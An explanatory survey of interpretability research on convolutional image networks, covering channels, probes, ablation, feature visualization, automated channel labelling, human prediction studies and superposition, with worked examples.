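# Finding and editing what a convolutional network encodes, and why it remains hard

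## What a convolutional network computes, and what it means to encode a feature

A convolutional neural network processes data arranged on a grid, most often the pixels of an image. The image passes through a series of layers, each of which slides small filters over the output of the layer before it. Engineers decide how many filters a layer has and how big they are, but training on examples sets the numbers in those filters and so determines what each one responds to. A network trained only to sort photographs into a thousand classes may come to hold internal numbers that track wheels, fur or curved edges, and its design doesn't show which numbers those are.

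A *feature* is a property of the input that a network may represent, such as the presence of a wheel. Its *encoding* is the pattern of internal numbers that represents it. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, includes trying to find these encodings and, more ambitiously, to change them.

Convolutional networks became the first test bed for interpretability research largely because they were the first deep networks to work well on a hard problem. In 2012 a network called AlexNet won ImageNet, a yearly contest in recognising photographs. The right label was missing from its five best guesses 16% of the time, against 26% for the runner-up. Within two years Zeiler and Fergus had made pictures showing that filters in its early layers responded to edges and those in deeper layers to increasingly complex patterns, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a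 survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026). Images also suit this work because researchers can often see whether the pictures that activate a filter have anything in common. Most interpretability research has since moved to transformers, the architecture behind chatbots, but convolutional networks are still widely used, including for image and video recognition and medical image analysis.

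### From pixels to activation maps

A colour photograph 224 pixels on a side is an array of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, with one value each for red, green and blue at every pixel. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced a family of networks that process these arrays almost entirely with 3×3 filters. The networks are called VGG, after the Oxford group that built them, and are the easiest to use for worked calculations.

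A 3×3 filter in the first layer holds 27 weights, nine for each colour. At each position in the image, the layer multiplies those weights by the 27 pixel values under the filter, adds up the products, and adds one more learned number, the bias. For filter k at row i and column j, the result is

z(k, i, j) = b(k) + Σ w(k, c, u, v) · x(c, i + u, j + v)

where x is the input, c runs over the input's channels (here the three colours), and u and v each run over −1, 0 and 1. The layer then applies a *ReLU*, or rectified linear unit, which replaces negative values with zero: a = max(0, z). Without some such nonlinear step, two convolutional layers in a row would amount to a single linear one, and depth would buy very little.

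The output of one filter across all positions is a *channel*. Its value at one position for one image is an *activation*, and the activations at all positions for that image form an *activation map*. Many papers call a channel a "neuron" or a "unit".

VGG's first layer has 64 filters and so produces 64 maps. Each filter in the next layer covers a 3×3 patch of all 64 maps. A later layer takes 64 maps as input and produces 128. Each of its filters has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights, so its 128 filters have 73,728 weights (plus 128 biases). This total does not depend on image size, because the layer applies the same filters at every position. The maps entering that layer are 112×112, so a single unit with a separate weight for every input would need 112 × 112 × 64 = 802,816 weights to produce one number.

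VGG applies *max pooling* between some of its layers. This keeps only the largest value in each 2×2 block of a map, halving the map's height and width. Five rounds of pooling shrink the maps from 224×224 to 7×7, while the number of channels grows from 64 to 512. Later layers therefore have less detail about where something is, but more channels for different kinds of response.

The region of the image that can affect an activation is its *receptive field*. One 3×3 layer gives a 3×3 field. If a second 3×3 layer follows directly, each of its activations depends on a 3×3 block of first-layer activations, whose windows overlap and together cover 5×5 pixels. A third layer extends this to 7×7. With C channels throughout, the three stacked layers need 27C² weights, fewer than the 49C² needed by a single 7×7 layer covering the same area.

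However, *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) found that only a fraction of the pixels in the nominal receptive field have a real effect on the activation, and that the distribution of influence across the field approaches a bell curve as networks get deeper. A researcher who attributes a high activation to everything in its receptive field will therefore often include pixels that contributed almost nothing.

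### Branches, shortcuts and the final classifier

Much of the channel-by-channel research described in later sections concerns InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced the network at about the same time as VGG. Its main building block runs 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 filters in parallel with a pooling branch, then stacks the results. A 1×1 filter mixes the channels at one position and ignores the neighbouring positions. In the first block that works at 14×14 resolution, the branches contribute 192, 208, 48 and 64 channels, or 512 in all, which gives 14 × 14 × 512 = 100,352 activations for every image. InceptionV1 has nine such blocks with 5,488 output channels in total, so there are many places where it could encode a feature such as a wheel.

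*Residual connections* came a year later, as a cure for a training problem. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, found that a plain 34-layer network did worse than an 18-layer one, with 28.54% error on ImageNet against 27.94%. Overfitting was not the cause, since the deeper network also had the higher error on its own training images. Their remedy was to let a block of layers compute a correction F(x) to its input x, and to pass on the sum:

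y = F(x) + x

With this change the 34-layer error fell to 25.03%. The resulting networks, called ResNets, are still common.

The shortcut makes a network harder to investigate. It adds a block's input to its output channel by channel, so the activation in channel 40 after a block combines that channel's earlier value with the block's correction. An encoding found at one layer may therefore have come, mostly intact, from several blocks earlier. Deleting one block's correction leaves the shortcut in place, so the network may perform much as before.

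The network ends with a classifier. InceptionV1 averages each of its last 1,024 maps to a single number, and a final layer computes a score for each of the 1,000 classes as a weighted sum of those averages. A *softmax* then turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. ResNets end similarly. VGG instead feeds its last 7×7 maps into three fully connected layers, which hold a separate weight for each position. In a network that plays a game, the final scores may stand for actions instead of classes, but the convolutional layers work the same way.

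### What the architecture gives an investigator

Convolution makes a channel easier to study in two ways. First, the channel applies the same filter everywhere, so what a researcher learns about its response to a pattern in one corner of the image mostly carries over to the middle. (The borders are an exception, because there the filter overlaps the zeros that pad the image.) Second, each channel produces an activation map that, unlike the output of an ordinary fully connected layer, can be laid over the image to show where the channel responds. Each cell of a 14×14 map lines up with a 16×16 block of a 224-pixel image. If a researcher thinks a channel responds to wheels, they can check whether the map is high over the wheels and low over the sky.

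Training adjusts the weights to improve the final scores, and usually neither the architecture nor the training objective specifies what an intermediate channel should represent. A channel's number is also arbitrary. In a plain network, swapping channels 17 and 90 in some layer, together with all the weights leading into and out of them, leaves every output unchanged. So if channel 17 responds to wheels in one network, we can't infer what channel 17 responds to in another copy trained from a different random start.

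A channel may be *polysemantic*, meaning that it responds to several things that seem unrelated, and a single feature may be spread over many channels.

### Decodable, used, editable

The claim that a network "encodes wheels" in a certain layer could mean that the layer's activations reveal whether a wheel is present, that the network relies on this information when it labels an image, or that changing the encoding would change the labels in some desired way. Papers often conflate these claims, but they need different tests, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

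A feature is *decodable* if some simple rule can recover it from the activations. The usual test is a *probe*, a small classifier (often linear) trained on the activations. To test for wheels, for example, a researcher freezes the network, collects activations for images with and without wheels, trains the probe to tell the two groups apart, and measures its accuracy on held-out images. Probing requires labelled examples but no changes to the network.

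Features can be decodable even from a network that has never been trained. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) fitted classifiers of this kind to untrained versions of AlexNet and ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network. Colour was perfectly decodable from AlexNet's last convolutional layer. On a separate set of images, shape and texture were each decodable from that layer with over 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing. An untrained network has not learned to use colour for any task, but its random filters keep much of the information in the image, in a scrambled form that a probe can learn to decode. A probe's accuracy on a trained network therefore means little without a comparison to the same probe on an untrained one.

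Even after training, how accurately a feature can be decoded does not reliably show how much the network uses it. When trained on ImageNet, AlexNet and ResNet-50 both tend to classify images by texture rather than shape. Yet in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), probes on AlexNet's convolutional layers recovered shape more accurately than texture (77.9% against 65.6%). In ResNet-50, texture was recovered more accurately than shape (80.9% against 66.2%). Shape was harder to decode from AlexNet's later, fully connected layers, which suggests that the network discards some shape information before it classifies the image. These results don't prove that AlexNet ignores shape, but they do show that ranking features by probe accuracy can give the wrong order of importance.

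A feature is *used* if the network's output depends on its encoding. To show this, a researcher has to change the activations that carry the feature, leave the rest of the computation alone, and compare the outputs. The simplest version is *ablation*, which removes a component's contribution. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper about causal claims in interpretability, distinguishes probing from intervening in terms borrowed from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A probe shows that the output or label y is associated with the activations h. An intervention estimates p(y | do(h := h′)), the distribution of outputs when someone sets the activations to a new value h′. The association can differ from the intervention's effect whenever a third factor influences both h and y. Wheels tend to appear on roads, so a probe for wheels may have learned to detect asphalt and could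 still score well on ordinary photographs.

A negative result is harder to interpret. If removing the encoding has no effect, the network may not have been using it, or it may hold the same information somewhere else, as Barez and colleagues point out.

A feature is *editable* if changing its encoding changes the network's behaviour as intended, so a test of editability has to start from a stated goal. Suppose someone wants a classifier to recognise cars even when their wheels are off. Ablating the wheel encoding might lower the "car" score, which would show that the network uses wheels but would be nearly the opposite of what the person wanted. A successful edit would keep the "car" score high for cars without wheels and leave the results for bicycles and everything else unchanged. The test therefore has to measure both the intended effect and any damage, using photographs that played no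 part in designing the edit.

Evidence that a network uses a feature does not guarantee this sort of control. Joshi and colleagues cite work on language models in which a probe was accurate but pushing activations along the same direction did not reliably change behaviour. In their view, a successful intervention supports conclusions only about the conditions in which it was tested. Conversely, a large enough push on almost any set of activations may change a network's answer, including a push to values that no real image would produce. Getting the desired output that way is not good evidence that the network normally produces it through the same mechanism.

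### Channels, directions and dictionary entries

This leaves open what to probe, ablate or edit. The obvious choice is a single channel, because the network is already divided into channels and each has its own activation map. There is also a mathematical reason to choose channels. ReLU acts on each channel separately, so the network would generally compute something different if ReLU were applied along rotated axes of the activation space. Barez and colleagues call axes singled out in this way a privileged basis. The argument also applies to the block outputs of the original ResNets, where a ReLU follows the addition at the end of each block. A privileged basis makes it more plausible that features align with channels, but does not guarantee it.

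The next candidate is a *direction*, a weighted combination of the channels in a layer. At each position in the 14×14 layer described above, the activations form a list of 512 numbers, a. A direction is another list of 512 numbers, v, and the strength of the response is their dot product, v · a. A single channel is the special case in which one entry of v is 1 and the rest are 0. Computing v · a at every position gives a map, as with a channel. In *Zoom In*, an essay based on detailed study of InceptionV1, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions, though they often found it most helpful to talk about individual channels. There are infinitely many directions, so an investigator needs some way to choose among them, such as a set of labelled examples.

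A *dictionary entry* is a direction that comes as part of a large learned set. A second network, usually a *sparse autoencoder*, learns to rebuild each list of activations approximately from a few entries:

a ≈ d₀ + s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + sₘdₘ

Here d₀ is a constant offset, each d is an entry, and most of the strengths s are zero for any given input. The number of entries m can be far larger than the number of channels. A 512-channel layer can have at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, so some of the entries in a dictionary of several thousand must overlap. Researchers use this many entries because of the hypothesis of *superposition*, that networks store more features than they have channels. An entry's strength differs from a plain dot product because the autoencoder computes it with a nonlinear step, which can set it to exactly zero when the feature seems to be absent.

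Nobody has shown that any of these is the right unit. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks do not divide naturally into their architectural parts, and that dictionaries rest on assumptions that may be useful without being true. The word "feature" also has no agreed formal definition. Joshi and colleagues apply it to any subspace of a network's representation, meaningful or not, whereas Barez and colleagues reserve it for structures that both predict a concept and have a causal effect on behaviour. Two papers may therefore report different numbers of features in the same network because they define the word differently.

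## Reading one channel at a time

Researchers trying to interpret a network have usually started with its individual channels. They collect the images that activate a channel most, synthesise an image that activates it even more strongly, propose a label such as "wheel", and test the label on images that were not used to choose it. The label is only a hypothesis until it is tested. The pictures make such hypotheses easy to believe, and much of the research since 2020 has measured how accurate they are.

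### The strongest images

To rank images, an investigator has to reduce each activation map to one number. Averaging over all positions favours images in which the pattern covers a large area, such as a photograph of a brick wall, while taking the maximum favours images with one strong instance of the pattern. The investigator then sorts a large set of photographs by this number and looks at the top few, often nine.

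Photographs show how the channel responds to realistic inputs, but they don't separate things that occur together. Dog eyes nearly always appear with dog faces, so nine photographs of dogs can't show whether a channel responds to the eyes, the fur or the whole face.

### Synthesising an image

Feature visualization tries to get around this by building an image from scratch. The standard recipe comes from an online article, *Feature Visualization* (2017), which applied it to InceptionV1. For channel k, the quantity to maximise is the average activation over an H×W map:

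A(k, x) = (1/HW) Σ a(k, i, j)

The optimiser starts from random noise x. It calculates how A would change if each pixel value rose slightly, then moves every pixel in the direction that increases A:

x ← x + η · ∂A/∂x

Here η is a small step size. Training a network uses the same kind of calculation but changes the weights instead of the images. After many steps, the image should contain whatever activates the channel. If eyes are enough to activate it, the objective does not reward adding the rest of the face.

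In practice, this simple version mostly produces high-frequency noise that activates the channel strongly but shows nothing recognizable. Such noise seems closely related to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a network give a wrong answer. Nobody fully understands why the noise forms, but pooling and filters that skip positions seem to be part of the cause, because both leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

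The remedy is *regularisation*, meaning extra terms or constraints that push the image towards something more natural. A typical objective is

maximise E[A(k, t(x))] − λR(x)

where t is a random small shift, rotation or rescaling, E is the average over such changes, R is a penalty for unnatural images, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The random changes matter because a noise pattern that works only when every pixel is exactly in place will score badly after a shift. For R, one common choice adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. This suppresses noise, but it also discourages sharp edges, which some channels really do respond to. A stronger approach searches only among images that a separate generative model can produce. These look the most realistic, but an investigator can't easily tell which details came from the channel and which from the generator.

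*Feature Visualization* places all these methods on a spectrum from adversarial noise, where there is no regularisation, to ordinary photographs. Moving towards photographs makes the picture easier to read but brings back the misleading correlations that the method was supposed to remove.

Another problem is that a single optimised image may show only one of the things that activate a channel. The article gives the example of an InceptionV1 channel whose image seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with two eyes and downward curves. The remedy was to optimise several images together, with a penalty for resembling one another. To measure resemblance, the method records how strongly each pair of channels in a layer responds at the same positions:

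G(i, j) = Σ a(i, p) · a(j, p)

with p running over positions. It then penalises the cosine similarity between one image's table of G values and another's. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so fur texture became the better hypothesis. Photographs broadly confirmed it, and they included a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur. Another channel produced cats, foxes and cars, though researchers have since reinterpreted that case, as the next section describes. The diversity penalty has its own cost, because it can add unrelated details just to make the images differ.

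### Scoring a label by overlap

Naming a channel by looking at pictures is slow and subjective. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced this with a scoring rule in *Network Dissection*. They assembled a dataset called Broden, in which people had marked where more than a thousand concepts appear, including objects, parts, materials and textures. Software added a colour name for every pixel.

For each channel k, the method finds a threshold T such that only 0.5% of the channel's activations, across all positions and all images, exceed it. It enlarges each activation map to the size of the image by interpolation and keeps the pixels above T. This gives a mask M, the region where the channel is unusually active. The score for a concept c with labelled region L is the *intersection over union*, with both sums taken over the dataset:

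IoU(k, c) = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

Suppose that the dataset had only three images, and we want to score a channel against "wheel":

| Image | Pixels above threshold | Pixels labelled "wheel" | Overlap | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, side view | 4,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Car door, no wheel | 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Bicycle | 0 | 9,000 | 0 | 9,000 |
| Total | 7,000 | 15,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |

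The score is 2,000 / 20,000 = 0.10. Bau and colleagues call a channel a detector for a concept if the score exceeds 0.04, and label the channel with its highest-scoring concept. Our channel would therefore count as a wheel detector, even though 71% of its active pixels are not on wheels and it misses 87% of the wheel pixels. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. Changing it affects how many detectors are counted in a network, although Bau and colleagues found that the ranking of networks stayed the same.

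The 0.5% threshold also limits which concepts can pass. Every pixel has a colour label, so the sums for a colour run over the whole dataset. If a colour fills more than an eighth of all pixels, even a channel whose mask lies entirely inside it scores below about 0.005 / 0.125 = 0.04 and fails.

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed raters the 15 most activating image regions for channels of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. Among channels that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of labels that people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 82% of the human labels but only 37% of the automatic ones, partly because Broden had few suitable words for simple patterns.

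The same paper offers some of the best evidence that channels are a sensible unit. The researchers applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of that last convolutional layer, which replaced each channel with a mixture of all of them. The rotation lost no information, since the next layer could undo it, yet the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. If every direction were equally readable, the number should have stayed about the same.

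However, the method can only find concepts that someone has marked in the dataset, and it gives each channel just one, as *CoSy* (2024), a benchmark for channel labels, points out. A high overlap also doesn't show that the network uses the channel as a wheel detector. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that the method omits the obvious check of removing the channel and seeing whether the network gets worse at anything involving wheels.

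### Labels from models and agents

Newer methods use image-text models, so they don't need marked regions. The best known of these models, CLIP, learned from captioned images to give a picture and a matching phrase similar lists of numbers. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to compare the images that most strongly activate a channel with a long list of candidate phrases. Describe-and-Dissect (DnD) doesn't use a list. One model captions the image regions that activate the channel, and a language model condenses the captions into a label.

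These methods propose labels after a single pass through the evidence. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes and tests labels over ten rounds. It starts with ten ImageNet class names, five that activate the channel strongly and five chosen at random. In each round, a small language model uses the scores so far to propose a new concept, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the channel's average activation on those pictures becomes the concept's score. After the last round, the language model also proposes a broader concept that covers the best three. For one unit, the initial guess was "pool table", but "weightlifting" activated it more, and the final step produced "physical exercise".

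The CoSy benchmark tests a finished label in much the same way. It generates pictures from the label and compares the channel's activations on them with its activations on control images. The resulting AUC is the probability that a random picture of the labelled concept activates the channel more than a random control, so 0.5 is guessing. Zaigrajew and colleagues also measured the correlation between a channel's activation and how well each image matches the label according to another image-text model. For 100 channels of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the averages were:

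| Method | AUC on generated images | Correlation across images |
|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.97 | 0.081 |
| INVERT (combines marked concepts) | 0.88 | 0.048 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.87 | 0.033 |
| DnD | 0.85 | 0.066 |

LINE leads in the first column partly because it picks its labels by how strongly generated pictures activate the channel. On the same architecture trained to recognise places, DnD had the higher correlation, 0.057 against 0.036. More importantly, all the correlations are tiny. Low values are partly expected when a concept is rare and a second model has to judge the match. Still, a label can pass the generated-picture test almost perfectly and barely predict how strongly the channel will respond to a photograph.

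Other systems hand the whole investigation to an agent. In MAIA (2024) and its successor OpenMAIA (2025), a language model that can process images writes code to fetch images that strongly activate the channel, generate new ones and edit existing ones. For example, it might remove the wheels from a photograph of a car to see whether the activation drops. This is closer to what a careful researcher would do, but it is not always reliable. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reran MAIA with a newer model and reported that about 10 channels of a ResNet-50 and 20 units of a vision transformer got no description on the first attempt. Some other models couldn't run the system because they failed to write working code or lost track of the images in a long prompt.

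Agents of this kind were still in use in late 2026. *AnyBottle* (2026) describes a version adapted from OpenMAIA that receives a channel's four strongest examples and can run up to 25 rounds before it has to answer. Its prompt includes a warning that the sample code in the instructions is not evidence about the channel, presumably because agents had been copying labels from that code. The number of model calls is also a problem, since running 25 rounds for each of the 5,488 block outputs in InceptionV1 would take 137,200 calls to a large model.

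Some researchers are trying to build labels into the model. The idw press release *When AI reveals what it sees* (2026) describes work at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics that adds a small network to a vision-language model. This network translates the activations for each image patch into concepts with readable names. The method is closer to the learned dictionaries discussed later than to labelling the original channels.

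### Can people predict what a channel will do?

If pictures of a channel explain it, someone who has studied them should be able to predict its response to a new image. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw nine images that activated a channel strongly and nine that activated it least, then had to say which of two new photographs activated it more. The reference images were synthetic in one condition and photographs in another.

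With synthetic images, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time, while guessing would have given 50%. With photographs, which the researchers had included as a simple baseline, they scored 92% and were nearly four seconds faster. Photographs again did better than synthetic images in a second experiment with 23 people, and experts did no better than lay people. Participants did slightly better on channels picked for being easy to interpret than on random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

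Photographs may have an unfair advantage here, since the test images were photographs too. The researchers respond that this is the right test because we want to know how networks behave on natural images. I find that persuasive, but it leaves open whether synthetic images are better at what their inventors meant them to do, which was to separate causes from things that merely occur alongside them.

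Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested that in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated an InceptionV1 channel and made two copies, each with a 90×90-pixel square covering a different area. One square reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. Someone who knows that a channel responds to dogs' eyes and not to whole faces should do well at this task.

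People recruited online were right 67% of the time, whether the reference images were synthetic, photographs, or a mixture of the two. With no reference images they scored 60%, and a simple rule, choosing the copy whose square covers the less varied patch of the image, scored 63%. The experiment gave no evidence that synthetic images are better at isolating causes, though a more precise method than covering a large square might have revealed some advantage.

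Bigger and more accurate networks were no easier to read. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the two-photograph test on 767 units from nine networks and collected over 130,000 responses from more than 1,900 people. The networks had from 6.8 million weights (InceptionV1) to 89 million, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. With photographs as references, people answered correctly around 80% of the time for every network. They did slightly worse on the newest designs than on InceptionV1, and they did better with photographs than with synthetic images on every network tested.

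A later control experiment casts doubt on small differences like these. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, reran the test for two of the networks but replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it was 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, apparently because people could use the least activating images to rule out the wrong answer. Relative to these baselines, the transformer does better than the ResNet, although its raw score was lower (80% against 83%). The advantage of photographs over synthetic images seems more reliable, since Borowski and colleagues also found it when they showed only one strongly activating image and no weak ones (73% against about 65%).

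Colin and colleagues therefore dropped the two-choice format. Their participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs and heatmaps for a feature, and then did one of two tasks. In the first, they clicked where they thought the feature would be active in a new photograph. The score is based on the percentile of the clicked activation within the heatmap, scaled so that a click on average activation gets 0.5. For example, if the average lies at the 70th percentile and the click at the 85th, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.75. In the second task, they described the feature in their own words. An image-text model scored how well each description fitted the images, and a language model scored how well different people's descriptions agreed.

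The study covered six vision transformers, with 377 participants and about 13,400 responses, and it tested entries from sparse autoencoders rather than channels. Its results therefore don't carry over directly to convolutional networks. The median scores for the five networks of similar size were:

| Network | Where (0–100, average spot = 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
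| ViT-B, trained on labelled images | 86 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

The network trained in the older way, on labelled images, was the easiest to read. Features confined to a small part of the image were easier to understand, although a correlation across six networks is weak evidence. Participants felt surest about DINOv2 but did worst on it in both of these measures, which suggests that confidence is a poor guide when labelling features by eye.

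### Do synthetic images take the same path?

A visualization could help people guess what activates a channel, yet activate it through different processing in earlier layers than natural images do. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested for this in InceptionV1. They used final-layer units because each corresponds to a known class. If a synthetic "cat" image shows how the network recognises cats, it should produce activations in the earlier layers similar to those from photographs of cats.

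For every layer they computed rank correlations r between the activations from different images, and placed the synthetic images on a scale:

similarity = (r(synthetic, same class) − r(different classes)) / (r(same class) − r(different classes))

The term r(synthetic, same class) compares a synthetic image with photographs of the same class, while the other terms compare photographs with other photographs. A value of 1 means that the synthetic cat resembles photographs of cats as much as they resemble one another. A value of 0 means that it resembles them no more than a photograph of an aeroplane does. The values were close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third.

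This is strong evidence against using those images to explain how the network classifies photographs. It is weaker evidence about channels in the middle of the network, because the test covered only final-layer units. An image optimised for an early curve detector also depends on far fewer layers, so there are fewer ways for it to be misleading.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what any method of this kind can guarantee. They treat a channel as a function f that takes an image and returns a number between 0 and 1. They assume that visualization works perfectly and yields the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those two values, f_max and f_min. Someone predicting f(x) for a new image x can always guess the midpoint of the two values and be wrong by at most (f_max − f_min)/2. Without further information, no prediction method can guarantee a smaller error,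 because for any method and any f, there is another function with exactly the same visualizations on which the method is off by at least that much. For example, two channels with identical visualizations might both peak on the same picture of a wheel, while one stays near zero for cats and the other comes close to its maximum for them.

The result holds for neural networks in general, including trained ones, and even for the easier task of deciding whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Exceptions require strong extra knowledge about f, such as a small, known limit on how fast it can change as the image changes.

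But this worst-case result only rules out a guarantee that visualizations are reliable. It doesn't show that they usually mislead, so it is consistent with people scoring 82% in the first experiment. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to explore rather than to confirm, and combining them with photographs. They also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it to make its visualizations mislead while its behaviour on photographs barely changes, which is why an outside auditor should not rely on visualizations alone.

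Researchers have responded with better ways of making the images. MACO breaks the image into waves of different frequencies, holds the strength of each at a level typical of photographs, and optimises only how they line up. Other methods optimise a text prompt for an image generator. LINE also generates pictures for this purpose, but doesn't need gradients. Changing the network can also help. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found that people did significantly better with synthetic images from a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than with those from an ordinary one, though photographs still worked better. The theorem still applies to more natural-looking images, because they too show only where the activation is highest.

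### Below the strongest activations

The nine images that activate a channel most strongly are 0.018% of a 50,000-image set. Even if all nine show wheels, the channel may respond to something else in the next thousand, and those weaker responses also feed into later layers.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel measured how people's accuracy changed when the reference images stayed the same but the test photographs came from less extreme parts of the ranking. With photographs as references, accuracy fell sharply at the 99th percentile (the 500th strongest image in a set of 50,000) and kept falling at the 95th and 85th. With synthetic references, a harder test brought accuracy close to chance. The units that people understood best in the easy version did not reliably stay the easiest. Activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top, so the units did not obviously behave differently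 on the harder images. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, found a similar decline using an automatic measure of image similarity instead of human participants.

A better way to test a label is to sample images from the channel's whole range of activation. For a supposed wheel channel, the investigator would count how many of the images sampled from each band of activation contain wheels, and separately check how the channel responds to a range of wheel images. The first check shows whether the channel also responds to other things, and the second shows whether it responds only to some wheels, such as those seen from the side.

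A channel's activations don't show everything it computes, because an activation of zero can arise in different ways. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, give the example of a banana channel that must not respond to ducks' bills. The bill's colour and shape may excite the channel, so negative weights from other channels have to cancel the excitation. To find such cases, they multiply each activation in an earlier layer by the gradient of the later channel with respect to it. The positive products add up to the total excitation E⁺, and the sizes of the negative ones add up to the inhibition E⁻. The channel's value before ReLU is then roughly E⁺ − E⁻. A duck's bill with E⁺ = 9 and E⁻ = 10 gives −1, which ReLU turns into 0. A blank wall with E⁺ = E⁻ = 0 also gives 0, so the two look identical in the activation map, but removing the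 inhibition would make the channel respond to the bill.

When applied to a well-known curve detector in InceptionV1, the method found photographs in which one curve excited the channel and another curve elsewhere inhibited it. Sometimes the excitation and inhibition came from the same spot, and those images were much harder to interpret. Superposition may be one reason for this overlap. In small artificial networks with too few hidden units for their task, Hamblin and colleagues saw excitation and inhibition cancel even for inputs unrelated to the output being studied.

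## When one channel responds to unrelated things

Channel 55 of block 4e, the seventh of InceptionV1's nine blocks, responds strongly to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. When researchers optimised several synthetic images for it at once, the results were cats, foxes and cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues used it as their example of a polysemantic channel. They decided that it wasn't responding to some subtle property shared by cats and cars, because the synthetic images contained cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which looked like separate targets.

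Any simple label for a polysemantic channel, such as one that responds to both cars and cats, will be wrong for some of the images that activate it. Deleting the channel to find out how the network recognises cars will also disturb the network's response to cats. If most channels in a layer are polysemantic, trying to understand the layer one channel at a time may not work at all.

*Zoom In* also described a circuit, which is a group of channels and the weights that connect them. One channel in block 4c detects cars by combining windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. The researchers found that it fed into several channels in the next layer that seemed to be mainly dog detectors, and they found no separate car channel there. Since the network had already isolated cars before mixing them with dogs, the mixing did not look like an unavoidable side effect of detecting either. Olah and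 colleagues called this mixing *superposition* and suggested that it saved channels. A car and a dog rarely occupy the same spot in a photograph, so later layers could recover which was present from the pattern across the dog channels.

Polysemanticity and superposition are easy to confuse. A channel is polysemantic if unrelated kinds of images activate it. Superposition is one hypothesis about why this happens, and it includes the further claim that later layers can still separate the mixed features.

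### Three features in two channels

Suppose that a layer has only two channels but needs to record three features: car, cat and boat. We can give each feature a direction of length 1, with 120° between any two of them:

car = (1, 0)
cat = (−0.5, 0.87)
boat = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network represents a cat by setting channel 1 to −0.5 and channel 2 to 0.87. The next layer reads each feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction and applying ReLU. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the other two. When only a cat is present, the dot products are therefore 1 for "cat" and −0.5 for "car" and "boat". ReLU turns the negative values into 0, so the next layer reads all three features correctly from two channels.

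| Features present | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | "Car" | "Cat" | "Boat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Boat | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Car and cat | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Car, channel 1 set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat, channel 1 set to zero | 0 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Cat, channel 2 set to zero | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

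Errors occur when features appear together. If a car and a cat are both present, each reads as 0.5, and if all three features are present, they cancel to zero. These errors are less frequent when the features are rare. If each feature is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, then at least one is present about 3% of the time, but two or more are present only about 0.03% of the time. The network therefore misreads about 1% of the inputs that contain any of the features, but it can represent a feature that it would otherwise have to drop.

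In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on artificial data. The networks learned arrangements like this one when features were rare, but kept only the most important features when features were common.

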